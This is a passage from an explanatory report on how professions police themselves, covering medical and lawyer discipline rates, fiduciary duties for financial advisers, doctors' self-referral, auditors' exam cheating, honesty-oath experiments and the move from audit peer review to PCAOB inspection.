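
The federation's totals make discipline look more common than it is. Boards took 8,813 actions in 2017, according to MDLinx's *Top disciplinary actions taken by medical boards*, but the federation also counts minor and administrative actions. The Maine Board of Licensure in Medicine complains in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) that the federation counts even a reduction in a doctor's punishment as a new action.

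Oshel and Steinbrook wrote *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* for Public Citizen, a consumer group that has long pressed boards to be stricter. They used the federal database to count only serious actions, meaning those that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as revocations, suspensions and restrictions. Boards took 1,489 serious actions in 2017 and 1,196 in 2023. From 2021 to 2023 they averaged 0.81 a year for every 1,000 licensed doctors.

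That is very small compared with the amount of harm in hospitals. Oshel and Steinbrook cite a government study estimating that 59,000 Medicare patients suffered preventable harm in hospital in a single month of 2008, and that nearly half of those cases involved substandard care. Most of these cases did not justify taking away a license, since good doctors also make mistakes. But with so many cases, probably more than about 1,200 doctors a year are dangerous enough to need a serious restriction.

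Some boards have failed to stop extremely dangerous doctors. In 2010 a nurse told Michigan's regulators that Farid Fata, a cancer specialist, was giving chemotherapy improperly. They closed the investigation without acting. Fata kept harming patients, some of whom did not have cancer, for two more years, until his office manager went to the federal authorities in 2013. A court sentenced him to 45 years in prison. Neither the difficulty of judging expert work nor a colleague's silence explains this failure, because the nurse was trained to recognize bad treatment and reported it to the right place.

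### When does the threat of losing a license work?

Removing a dangerous practitioner protects his future clients. The threat of removal is also supposed to restrain everyone else, and a simple formula from the economics of crime gives the conditions under which it should. Let *G* be what a practitioner gains from an act of misconduct, *L* the value of keeping the license, and *p* the chance of being caught and removed. Someone who cares only about money will behave if

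*p* × *L* > *G*

*L* is the extra income the license brings over the rest of a career, compared with the next best job. Suppose a surgeon earns $130,000 a year more than she could without a license and has 30 years left to work. At 5% interest, her license is worth about $2 million. If she could gain $50,000 by billing for unnecessary operations, the threat of losing her license deters her only if *p* is above 2.5%.

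| Extra pay from the license | Years left to work | Value of the license (*L*) | *p* needed to deter a $50,000 fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130,000 a year | 30 | $2 million | 2.5% |
| $130,000 a year | 5 | $563,000 | 8.9% |
| $26,000 a year | 30 | $400,000 | 12.5% |

Nobody knows the real value of *p*, because nobody knows how much misconduct goes unnoticed, but the Illinois figures allow a rough guess. If one in ten of the lawyers under investigation deserved removal, that would be about 400 lawyers. Of these, 31 lost their licenses, so *p* would be about 8%, enough to deter only the first practitioner in the table. If clients also complained about just a quarter of the lawyers who deserved removal, *p* would be about 2%, which would deter none of the practitioners.

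The middle row suggests that practitioners close to retirement are harder to deter. ARDC found that lawyers with at least 40 years in practice made up 12% of the profession but nearly 18% of those disciplined in 2025. However, the number of cases is small, and ARDC suggests other reasons, including changing work habits and less oversight.

The formula also complicates the case against licensing. Critics count rents, the extra income practitioners earn because entry is restricted, as a cost to clients, but they are also part of what a dishonest practitioner stands to lose. If anyone could become a surgeon and surgeons earned only what other jobs paid, those who lost their licenses would lose little income.

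This is a fairly weak defense of high rents. *L* also includes pay that only compensates for the cost of training, so members of a profession can have a lot to lose without earning any rent. And doubling *p* deters as much as doubling *L*. Clients pay for a higher *L* every time they use the service, while raising *p* mostly requires more investigators and boards that are willing to act. A very valuable license may even reduce *p*, if colleagues and board members hesitate to take away someone's livelihood.

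Many practitioners who harm clients aren't weighing a gain against the risk of losing their license. A surgeon may not realize that his technique is poor, for example. Of the 63 lawyers sanctioned in Illinois in 2025, 24 had a known problem with addiction or mental health. Threatening such people will not achieve much, but removing them can still protect their clients, and treatment or supervision may sometimes do it better.

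### Colleagues who know

Self-regulation relies on practitioners to report the bad work they recognize. In 2010 the medical journal *JAMA* published a survey of roughly 2,000 American doctors by Catherine DesRoches and colleagues. According to *The opioid‐impaired provider*, 17% of the doctors knew of a colleague who was unfit to practise, and almost a third of those had not reported that colleague to any relevant authority. More than a third of all the doctors surveyed did not fully agree that they should report such colleagues. Doctors' reasons for not reporting included fear of retaliation and the belief that someone else would do it, that nothing would happen, or that the punishment would be too harsh.

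About two thirds of the doctors who knew of an unfit colleague said they had reported that colleague, which is more than one would expect under a universal code of silence. But doctors may exaggerate how often they report, and the figure would include reports to a hospital department head that never reached the licensing board. Doctors who believe that reporting is useless may also be right, as the nurse who reported Fata found.

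Each practitioner also has a reason to leave reporting to others. The whole profession benefits when a dishonest member is removed, but the person who reports him risks losing referrals or making an enemy at work. One remedy is to punish members who don't report misconduct.

In 1988, the Illinois Supreme Court suspended a lawyer named James Himmel for a year because he had not reported another lawyer's theft. His client's previous lawyer had taken about $23,000 of the money she received after a motorcycle accident. Himmel negotiated an agreement under which that lawyer would pay her $75,000 and she would not pursue criminal charges or professional discipline. Himmel took no fee, and his client did not want him to report the theft. The court held that her wishes did not excuse him, since the rules required him to report another lawyer's dishonesty if he learned of it from information that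 was not confidential.

The decision alarmed lawyers across the country, because other states had similar rules but hardly ever enforced them. In Illinois, reports by lawyers became an important source of cases, and ARDC attributed to them a third of the formal complaints that panels approved in 2013. Yet lawyers made at most about 11% of all complaints in 2025, when clients, opposing parties and a mixed group that includes witnesses and relatives accounted for almost 89%. These figures are from different years, but they suggest that a lawyer's report is much more likely than a client's to lead to a formal complaint. Lawyers may recognize misconduct that clients cannot, though they may also report only the most obvious cases.

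California did not require lawyers to report each other's misconduct until 2023, after the scandal over Thomas Girardi, a prominent trial lawyer who had stolen millions of dollars from his clients. The state bar had opened about 200 files on him over four decades before the state's supreme court disbarred him in 2022. A duty to report would not have been enough in his case, because many people had already complained.

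Compulsory reporting can also be abused. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting*, a small 2025 survey, asked doctors about anonymous reports in hospitals. Only 28% said they were always told when someone filed a report about them, and one doctor wrote that the head of his department "targets enemies". Doctors who felt mistreated were probably more likely to answer, so the survey can't show how common the abuse is, but it shows why a board cannot assume that every report is true.

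Some kinds of misconduct can be detected without relying on a colleague to report them. Illinois requires banks to notify the state's Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC) whenever a lawyer overdraws an account that holds clients' money. Since 2012 ARDC has opened 3,822 investigations this way, and only 60 have led to formal discipline, because most overdrafts are bookkeeping mistakes. The rule also doesn't catch a lawyer who steals but keeps enough in the account to cover the checks. Still, it works even when the client suspects nothing.

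### The Licensing Racket

For her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025), Vanderbilt law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth studied how boards make these decisions. She regularly attended board meetings, mostly in Tennessee, and interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions, according to a review by the Archbridge Institute, which favors licensing reform. She argues that boards make it too hard to enter a profession and too rarely expel members.

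Allensworth describes a barber from Michigan who could not work in Tennessee because he could not pass its exam without an interpreter, and a hair braider who had to work illegally. Her chapter "The Fallen Professional" follows doctors whom boards disciplined but allowed to continue practising. A license is supposed to guarantee even the poorest patient a minimum standard, but in an extract in The Practice's *Introducing the May/June 2026 Issue* (2026), Allensworth says that disciplining these doctors "shuffles them to the bottom of the barrel". Hospitals and well-informed patients avoid a doctor with a bad record, so he ends up treating people who have less choice or don't know to check.

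Kyle Rozema similarly found in *Professional Discipline and the Labor Market*, which The Practice summarizes, that disciplined lawyers often left law firms to work alone or in small practices, where nobody supervises them closely and clients tend to know less about the law. A mild sanction may therefore increase the danger to some clients. In Illinois, 17 of the 63 lawyers sanctioned in 2025 had been disciplined before.

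Allensworth's method is good for learning how board members reason, which counts of sanctions don't show. It is less useful for measuring how often they are too lenient, because she mostly watched one state, Tennessee. Tennessee may also have been changing, since its main medical board took 11 serious actions in 2020 and 26 in 2023, while the national total fell slightly.

She contrasts this leniency with boards' eagerness to pursue people who work without a license. In *The Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards*, a Cato Institute paper, Slivinski (2025) argues for abolishing most licenses and presents evidence for the same criticism. By law, practitioners must hold a majority of seats on about 85% of the country's more than 1,700 boards. In one study of Idaho, more than half of the enforcement actions only checked whether people had a license, sometimes through sting operations.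 Slivinski also cites an analysis of several states in which boards often put more effort into pursuing unlicensed work than into pursuing bad work by licensees.

Self-interest can produce this pattern, as it did when North Carolina's dentists drove out cheaper teeth whiteners. But a board with a small budget could also end up with mostly unlicensed cases, even if it had no wish to protect its members. It can prove that someone has no license by checking a register, while proving incompetence may take medical records, expert witnesses and a long hearing against a doctor with a good lawyer. ARDC also points out that clients can lose money or important rights through unlicensed legal work. Boards are better judged by what they do after a client has been harmed, so their low rates of removal support Allensworth's argument more than the number of raids on unlicensed barbers does.

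### Why does Ohio discipline more doctors than Indiana?

Ohio and Indiana are neighbors, but they discipline doctors at such different rates that misconduct alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Oshel and Steinbrook found that between 2021 and 2023, Ohio took 1.82 serious disciplinary actions a year for every 1,000 doctors, while Indiana took 0.17. Indiana's board averaged about five a year, and at Ohio's rate it would have taken about 57. That difference is too large to be due to chance, and it is hard to believe that misconduct is eleven times as common among Ohio's doctors.

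If a dishonest doctor in Ohio had a 5% chance of losing her license, a similar doctor in Indiana might have less than a 0.5% chance. By the formula, the Indiana license would have to be worth more than $10 million to deter a $50,000 fraud.

The federation's head, Humayun Chaudhry, has objected to comparisons like this because boards differ in their resources, independence, staffing and legal powers, HealthLeaders reported. He said it makes more sense to follow one state over time. Those differences may explain why a board is weak, but they don't help the patients of a doctor it fails to stop. Following one state can also raise questions. Pennsylvania's main medical board took 84 serious actions in 2017, 30 in 2021 and none in 2023, according to the federal database. A fall to zero is hard to explain in a state with almost 56,000 licensed doctors unless some actions are missing from the database,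 as they may be.

Boards that discipline lawyers say formal sanctions are the wrong measure of their work. ARDC filed 83 formal complaints in 2013 and 48 in 2025, and says it now puts more effort into education and early help. In Massachusetts, lawyers with no previous record who commit minor violations can agree to take a course or get help running their office instead of being disciplined. Officials there say they would never offer this if a client had been harmed. Such programs may well prevent more harm than a reprimand would, but outsiders cannot easily tell a board that is preventing misconduct from one that is overlooking it, because both report few sanctions.

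A high rate of discipline does not prove that patients are safer. Oshel and Steinbrook counted sanctions, not injuries, and they acknowledge that no objective standard exists for how many sanctions a board should impose. A state could in principle punish too many doctors or the wrong ones.

Funding and board membership seem to affect how professions discipline their members. Spending on lawyer discipline in 2023 ranged from less than $100 per lawyer in Ohio and South Dakota to more than $400 in California and Hawaii, according to an ABA survey that The Practice cites. Ohio is the strictest state for doctors, so a state that is strict with one profession does not necessarily spend much on disciplining another. Researchers have found that medical boards impose severe sanctions more often when they have enough money and staff, are more independent of the state government, and include members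 who are not doctors. These are only associations, but the last one suggests that outsiders may be more willing than colleagues to end a doctor's career, even before a state replaces professional control with an outside regulator.

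## Do codes of conduct and fiduciary duties change behavior?

A duty of loyalty that clients can enforce in court seems to change how professionals behave. The best evidence comes from American financial advisers, who sell somewhat better retirement products in states whose courts impose the duty on them. Codes and oaths that rely on conscience have a weaker record of changing behavior, especially when professionals stand to gain by breaking them.

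### What a fiduciary owes

A client who hires an expert cannot write instructions for every situation, and trying to would waste the expertise she is paying for. She also cannot judge the expert by results alone. *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors Under the Law of Agency* (Sitkoff, 2013) explains fiduciary duty as a legal response to this problem. The expert may use his discretion, but the client can later ask a court to review how he used it.

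The duty of loyalty forbids a fiduciary to use his position for his own benefit or a third party's without the client's consent. Without it, for example, he may not sell her his own bonds or take a fee for moving her cash into a particular fund. Such a secret deal is a breach even if the price was fair and she lost nothing. The duty of care requires reasonable skill, and a court will judge someone hired for a special skill against others who have it.

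A client can consent to a conflict of interest, but only after the fiduciary has told her the facts that would reasonably affect her decision. The deal must still be fair, and he has to prove both the disclosure and the fairness. If he breaches his duty, she can claim compensation for her loss or make him hand over his profit, and in some cases she can also claim punitive damages.

Disclosing a conflict of interest may do little good by itself. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their conflict was secret, and about $24 when the guesser knew of it. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. Advisers may have exaggerated to make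 up for the discount, or felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. Nobody in the experiment risked a lawsuit, though, and fiduciary law requires the deal to be fair as well as disclosed.

### How it differs from a contract and a code

Lawyers and trustees owe fiduciary duties automatically. In other relationships, courts decide from the facts whether someone owes them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which considers the same duties for AI systems, lists signs that a court may look for, such as presenting oneself as an expert and having a person's complete trust. A neighbor who recommends a stock over dinner is unlikely to owe fiduciary duties, but a broker who has managed a widow's savings for years might.

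People who make an ordinary contract may look after their own interests. A car dealer, for example, doesn't have to tell a buyer that another dealer is cheaper. A fiduciary has to put the client first, even in situations their agreement doesn't cover, where courts work out the fiduciary's duties by asking what the two would have agreed to. The two can change many of these duties by agreement, but a client cannot authorize an adviser to act in bad faith.

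A voluntary code is weaker than a fiduciary duty because a client usually can't sue someone just for breaking it. A court may still use the code as evidence of what a careful practitioner would do. Licensing boards and courts turn some codes into binding rules, but the penalty for breaking those rules is professional discipline, which is rare.

### Whom does a professional serve first?

The four professions give different answers, and the client does not always come first.

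| Profession | First duty | Who usually pays | What the duty may require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | The patient | Insurers, governments or patients | Advising against a profitable operation |
| Lawyers | The client, within duties to the court | The client | Correcting false evidence, even if the client objects |
| Auditors | Investors who rely on the accounts | The company under audit | Refusing to approve the company's accounts |
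| Engineers | Public safety | A client or employer | Warning the authorities about a dangerous design |

The American Bar Association's model rules allow, but do not require, a lawyer to reveal that a client's bridge is likely to kill someone. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code requires an engineer to notify an appropriate authority if the client overrules the engineer's warning about such a bridge.

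Some of these duties are hard to enforce. American courts often call doctors fiduciaries, but they mostly handle bad treatment as malpractice. In *Neade v. Portes* (2000), a widow alleged that her husband's doctor had denied him a heart test while receiving money from a fund that rewarded doctors for limiting such care. The Illinois Supreme Court would not let her sue separately for breach of fiduciary duty because it thought the claim duplicated her malpractice case.

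Auditors have the most awkward position, because they are paid by the company they examine and not by investors. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that a lender that relied on a careless audit could not sue the auditors for negligence, since it was not their client. Later laws gave investors more ways to sue, and in 1984 the US Supreme Court called the auditor a "public watchdog", but many claims require proof of more than carelessness.

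### Advisers on two sides of a state border

American financial advisers provide a good test because some owe a fiduciary duty and others do similar work without one. Many sell deferred annuities, retirement contracts in which a customer's savings grow for some years before she draws an income. When the data for the study below were collected, advisers registered only as broker-dealers had to recommend a "suitable" product, but could choose whichever suitable product paid them most. Advisers also registered as investment advisers owed a federal fiduciary duty. In some states, courts had ruled that broker-dealers were fiduciaries too.

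*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) studied 22,472 contracts that one large company sold between 2013 and 2015 in counties along the borders between states with different rules. Customers on the two sides were similar, and the company offered them the same contracts.

The researchers compared broker-dealers on either side of each state border. To account for differences in customers' preferences, they then subtracted any difference between the doubly registered advisers, who owed the federal duty on both sides. If customers in one state preferred better annuities, both groups should have sold more of them there.

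The fiduciary duty raised the risk-adjusted expected annual return on annuities sold by broker-dealers by 0.25 percentage points, compared with an average return of 2.8%. On the average broker-dealer contract of about $119,000, the customer would have roughly $6,700 more after 15 years. Broker-dealers with the duty sold more annuities that protect customers from market losses. The riskier annuities they sold offered more investment funds, with better ratings.

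Bhattacharya and colleagues calculated these returns by assuming that customers manage their contracts perfectly, which many don't. But the estimate hardly changed when the researchers assumed that 1% of customers a year would cancel early and pay a penalty. A more serious limitation is that all the contracts came from one company.

A fiduciary duty improved broker-dealers' advice relative to that of similar broker-dealers without one, but the study does not show that customers should simply look for an adviser who has the duty. Even where broker-dealers had no fiduciary duty, the annuities they sold had slightly higher risk-adjusted returns than those sold by the doubly registered advisers. The two groups worked for different kinds of firms and may have attracted different customers.

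### Why would the threat of a lawsuit work?

Customers mostly cannot tell whether their adviser is a fiduciary, so they were probably not giving fiduciaries more business because of the duty. They can learn about the duty later, if they complain or go to arbitration or court.

Damages alone would be a weak deterrent. Suppose an adviser earns an extra $4,000 by recommending an annuity that costs the customer $7,000. If one in ten such customers wins full compensation, the adviser expects to pay $700 per sale and still gains $3,300. Expected damages would exceed the extra earnings only if more than half of these customers won. But even a failed complaint takes time and leads to legal fees, and employers may supervise advice more closely to avoid complaints. Some advisers may also have taken the duty seriously because they thought it was right, and the study can't separate these reasons.

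Critics say that the fiduciary duty burdens honest firms as well as dishonest ones, and they are partly right. The duty reduced the number of broker-dealer firms in a county by about 16%. The total number of firms fell by an estimated 9%, though this could be due to chance. But the products broker-dealers sold also improved, which is evidence that the duty changed their advice. Added paperwork alone would have closed some firms without giving the others a new reason to change their advice.

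In the researchers' simulations, a stricter duty improved advice further but drove out more firms. It also did better than barring firms known for bad advice, because a ban would not change what the remaining firms sold. That is a point in favor of legal duties over licensing alone, at least in this market, since a license can exclude the worst practitioners without giving the rest a reason to improve.

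In 2014, federal regulators imposed a fiduciary duty on the advisers that towns and other public bodies hire when they borrow by issuing bonds. *Fiduciary Duty in the Municipal Bonds Market* (2024) concludes that the duty may have improved the average result for borrowers and finds that advisers' fees did not rise.

### The Labor Department's rule

Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, whose value depends on investment funds. Insurers usually pay brokers higher commissions for selling more expensive annuities. They found that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

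In 2016 the US Department of Labor put forward a rule holding brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement savings. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%. The drop supports the border study but is weaker evidence, because the rule was national and other market changes could have contributed. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018.

The department tried again in 2024, and industry groups sued. Courts in Texas suspended the new rule before it took effect and struck it down in March 2026, according to the Department of Labor's *Retirement Security Rule* (2026). Federal pension law therefore still uses a 1975 test to determine who is a fiduciary. One of its five conditions is that the adviser gives advice regularly, as Mondaq's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule And 2020 Interpretation Of Five-Part Test* (2026) explains. Someone who advises a retiring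 worker only once, on moving her savings out of her employer's plan, may owe her no fiduciary duty under that law.

That month, Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026) said that the department would not write a replacement, while The Daily Upside's *Bye-Bye, Biden-Era Fiduciary Rule. Here's What Comes Next* said to expect a new rule later in the year. Other rules still apply, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, which has required brokers since 2020 to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending securities. The border study's data end in 2015, before that regulation took effect, so adding a fiduciary duty today might improve advice by less than the study found.

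Finseca (2026), a financial industry group, welcomed the end of the 2024 rule. It cites a Deloitte study finding that more than 10 million accounts lost access to professional advice after the 2016 rule. A trade association for securities firms commissioned that study, and savers who lost one kind of advice may have been able to find another. But the fall in the number of broker-dealer firms near state borders makes it reasonable to worry about access to advice, especially for people with small accounts.

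### Doctors who own the scanner

Medicine has long had a code that puts the patient first. In 1990 Bruce Hillman and colleagues studied how well doctors followed it when they earned money from the tests they ordered. They examined insurance claims for 65,517 episodes of care for common problems such as back pain. Doctors with imaging equipment in their own offices ordered scans and X-rays at least four times as often as doctors who sent patients to a radiologist.

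Doctors who expect to order many scans have more reason to buy a scanner, so ownership may not fully explain why owners order more. The US Government Accountability Office (2012) partly addressed this problem by following the same doctors over time. Those who began to profit from their own referrals in 2009 ordered about 67% more MRI and CT scans for Medicare patients in 2010 than in 2008. Orders fell slightly among doctors whose arrangements had not changed. Some doctors may still have bought a scanner because they expected more patients to need scans, but the comparison is fairly strong evidence that ownership changes decisions.

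The medical profession had trouble agreeing on what its code required. In 1991, the American Medical Association's ethics council advised against most referrals to facilities in which the doctor had invested. In June 1992, the association's delegates voted that these referrals were acceptable if the patient knew about the investment, but they reversed that decision in December.

Congress had meanwhile begun to ban such referrals for Medicare patients, first for laboratory tests and later for imaging and other services. But the law exempts many tests that doctors provide within their own practices, so the doctors in the 2012 study could profit legally.

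Loyalty is hard to enforce here because ordering more scans isn't always worse care. A doctor can nearly always think of something a scan might find, so he may sincerely believe he ordered it for the patient, and a rule against disloyalty won't stop him if he doesn't think he is being disloyal.

### Auditors who cheated on ethics exams

The SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022) describes how auditors at Ernst & Young (EY), one of the four largest accounting firms, cheated for years on exams needed to get and keep their licenses, though they almost certainly knew the rules. CPA Practice Advisor's *EY Nailed With Record $100 Million Fine From the SEC* reports that 49 of them sent or received answers to ethics exams between 2017 and 2021. Hundreds more cheated on other compulsory courses.

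EY had found exam cheating between 2012 and 2015. It responded by adding warnings and reminders of its code of conduct to the exams, according to Tonkovic (2022), in *Ernst & Young's $100M penalty for ethics exam cheating is largest ever*. The head of the American firm warned staff again in June 2019. At least 91 auditors cheated afterward, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Imposes Largest-Ever Audit-Firm Penalty in Exam-Cheating Case*.

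The code also required employees to report unethical conduct, but many who knew about the cheating did not report it. Peirce (2022), an SEC commissioner, dissented from the order because she doubted that EY had a legal duty to correct a misleading answer it had given investigators. But she agreed that the cheating was serious and had continued after the firm disciplined some of those involved.

The warnings may still have helped. Most of EY's thousands of US auditors were not caught cheating, and nobody knows how many would have cheated without them. But the case shows that auditors can cheat despite a written code, an ethics exam and repeated warnings.

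Other firms had the same problem. The PCAOB (2024), the American regulator of company auditors, fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million over widespread sharing of test answers and false statements to investigators. A year later it fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY a total of $8.5 million after finding misconduct related to training tests by hundreds of people at each firm (PCAOB, 2025). Employees probably saw many of these tests as a chore, so people who share answers might not falsify audits. But the tests were supposed to support both competence and integrity.

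### Do oaths and reminders make people honest?

For a time, psychologists seemed to have found a simple way to reduce cheating. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported an experiment in which people did number puzzles for money and could lie about how many they had solved. Those who first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed 1.45 fewer solutions than those who recalled books they had read in school.

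Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2018) had 25 laboratories repeat the experiment with the same procedure. Their main analysis covered 4,674 people. Those who had recalled the Commandments claimed on average 0.11 more solutions than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A related 2012 paper reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. The same researchers and two colleagues failed to replicate the result in 2020. The journal retracted the paper in 2021, after other researchers showed that someone had apparently fabricated data in one of its experiments.

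Reminding people of their profession could make them less honest if its culture is bad. In 2014 Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal asked 128 employees of a large bank to toss coins in private and report the results. They could earn money by reporting wins. Those who had first answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2% of the time, compared with 51.6% for those who had answered questions about everyday life. Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and did not find this effect.

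Explicit promises have done better than reminders. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, in a game where players could keep more money by under-reporting their income. Ten of the oaths raised honest payment by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect, and experts failed to predict which oaths would work best.

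A doctor or lawyer usually takes an oath once, at the start of a career, while the players made their promise just before they had a chance to cheat. The results therefore support asking an auditor to sign a specific promise before each audit more than they support a single oath at graduation. But the players stood to gain only small sums, and an auditor might still break that promise if a client threatened to hire another firm.

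### What courts can enforce

Courts are best at enforcing the part of loyalty that concerns money. A court can find out whether an adviser secretly took a commission on a product he recommended, and that payment is a breach whether or not the product was bad. This rule works well for credence goods such as financial advice, where clients often can't tell whether a recommendation was good.

The duty of care is harder to enforce. Proving that work was careless usually requires a visible injury and expert witnesses from the same profession. Duties to investors and the public are harder still to enforce, because the people they protect may not know that the auditor or engineer exists until a company fails or a bridge falls. Until then, the public has to rely on the professional's habits unless someone else checks the work.

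Courts can do least about a conflict of interest when people know about it but can't see the harm it does. Many surgeons openly earn more when they operate, so there is no secret payment to uncover. Patients rarely learn whether they needed the operation, so the advice they get depends mostly on the surgeon's own idea of what a good surgeon would do.

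## What changed when outside regulators took over from professions?

American audit firms inspected one another until 2002, when Congress gave the job to an outside regulator. Several studies suggest that audits then improved. Britain and parts of Canada have also taken power from doctors' and lawyers' own organizations, but nobody has shown that patients or clients are better off as a result.

### When audit firms reviewed one another

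Investors see an auditor's signed opinion but not the work behind it. From 1977 the accountants' national association, the AICPA, ran peer reviews for firms that audited public companies. Every three years, each firm hired another to examine its quality controls and a sample of its audits. A Public Oversight Board monitored the reviews, but it depended on the profession for money and could not punish anyone. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked the board to check whether auditors were obeying the rules on independence, such as the ban on owning shares in their clients, but the AICPA refused to pay for the work.

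Reviewers could recognize a bad audit, but they had little reason to report one. The firm under review chose and paid them. Only five very large firms remained by 1998, and a firm that was hard on a rival could expect the same when it was reviewed. None of the five ever failed a review. A firm could also ask reviewers to skip an audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, although such audits were among the most likely to have gone wrong.

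Arthur Andersen, one of the five, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron was hiding debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised colleagues on accounting rules, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off its Enron work. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated several years of profits by nearly $600 million, and in December it went bankrupt.

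Deloitte reviewed Andersen that year and concluded, in a report released in January 2002, that Andersen's system gave reasonable assurance that its audits met professional standards. Any review based on a sample can miss a bad audit, so missing Enron doesn't prove that peer review was useless. But Andersen employed someone who understood what was wrong and overruled him to please a client, so a lack of expertise was not the problem.

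Andersen's staff had also destroyed documents about Enron, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all of its staff. Its collapse left only four very large firms, which makes it hard for a regulator to threaten to close another one, because many of the biggest companies would struggle to find a new auditor.

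### What Congress gave the new regulator

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, weeks after another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, revealed an accounting fraud worth billions of dollars. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

| | Peer review before 2002 | PCAOB inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the audits | Another audit firm | The regulator's own staff |
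| Who pays | The firm under review | Public companies and brokers, through a compulsory fee |
| How often | Every three years | Every year for firms with more than 100 public clients, otherwise at least every three years |
| What the public can read | A short opinion on the firm | A description of each seriously flawed audit, without the client's name |
| Penalties | Mostly advice and follow-up | Fines, bans and loss of registration |

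The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members, and the Act requires exactly two of them to be accountants. Outsiders took control of the inspections, but most of the inspectors are experienced auditors, since judging an audit still takes an accountant's training.

The same Act banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also made independent directors, not managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. The company still pays the auditor, so the basic conflict of interest remains. Because all these rules changed at about the same time, a simple comparison of audits before and after 2002 cannot isolate the effect of inspection.

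### Did inspections improve audits?

Some of the worst auditors left the market, which is the screening effect that licensing is supposed to have. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These firms were worse than those that stayed, judging by their inspection and peer review reports and their compliance with PCAOB rules. Their clients' new auditors were more likely than they had been to issue a "going concern" warning, which tells investors that a company may not survive the next year.

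Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied whether investors came to trust companies' accounts more. They compared companies that came under oversight at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended. If two similar companies each announce $10 million more profit than investors expected, but investors suspect that half of only one company's surprise is creative accounting, the other company's shares should rise about twice as much.

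Share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once oversight began, and investors traded more when companies filed their annual reports. This is good evidence that oversight made investors more confident in the accounts, but weaker evidence that their confidence was justified, since they may have trusted the new regulator too much.

Research on foreign auditors comes closer to measuring audit quality directly. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect any firm that audits a company listed in the United States, but some governments, including China's for many years, kept its inspectors out. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. The auditors it could inspect issued more going concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer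 signs of manipulating profits.

Countries that admit inspectors may differ from the others in ways that also affect audits. Auditors may issue more warnings just to protect themselves from criticism. But such warnings would not by themselves reduce the manipulation of profits, so the drop in manipulation is harder to dismiss.

The benefits seem to have spread to audits that the inspectors could not examine. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used PCAOB-registered auditors. Audits of these companies improved more after the auditor's first inspection than the threat of an inspection could explain. An auditor that only wanted to impress inspectors would have had no reason to improve this work, so the auditors probably changed their general methods.

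### KPMG and the leaked lists

Inspections are less informative if the firm knows which audits the inspectors will choose. In 2015 KPMG, whose inspection results had been poor, hired a PCAOB employee named Brian Sweet, who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits his former colleagues planned to inspect. People still at the PCAOB later leaked more. KPMG staff then reviewed some of the audits due for inspection and revised the paperwork after the firm had signed its opinions. Someone inside KPMG reported the leak in 2017, and the firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and cheating on training exams.

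A firm that learns in advance which audits inspectors will check can greatly improve its published results without fixing most of its flawed work. Suppose 400 of a firm's 1,000 audits are flawed and inspectors choose 50, of which 20 would normally be flawed. If the firm repairs 15 of those 20 before the inspection, its published deficiency rate falls from 40% to 10%, but 385 of its 1,000 audits are still flawed. Outside audits of AI developers could mislead in the same way.

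The leak also exposed a problem with using experts as inspectors. Inspectors need to know how large audit firms work, and that knowledge makes the firms they inspect want to hire them. A regulator can restrict inspectors from taking those jobs, but it may then find it harder to recruit people who understand the work.

### Why did deficiency rates fall so far?

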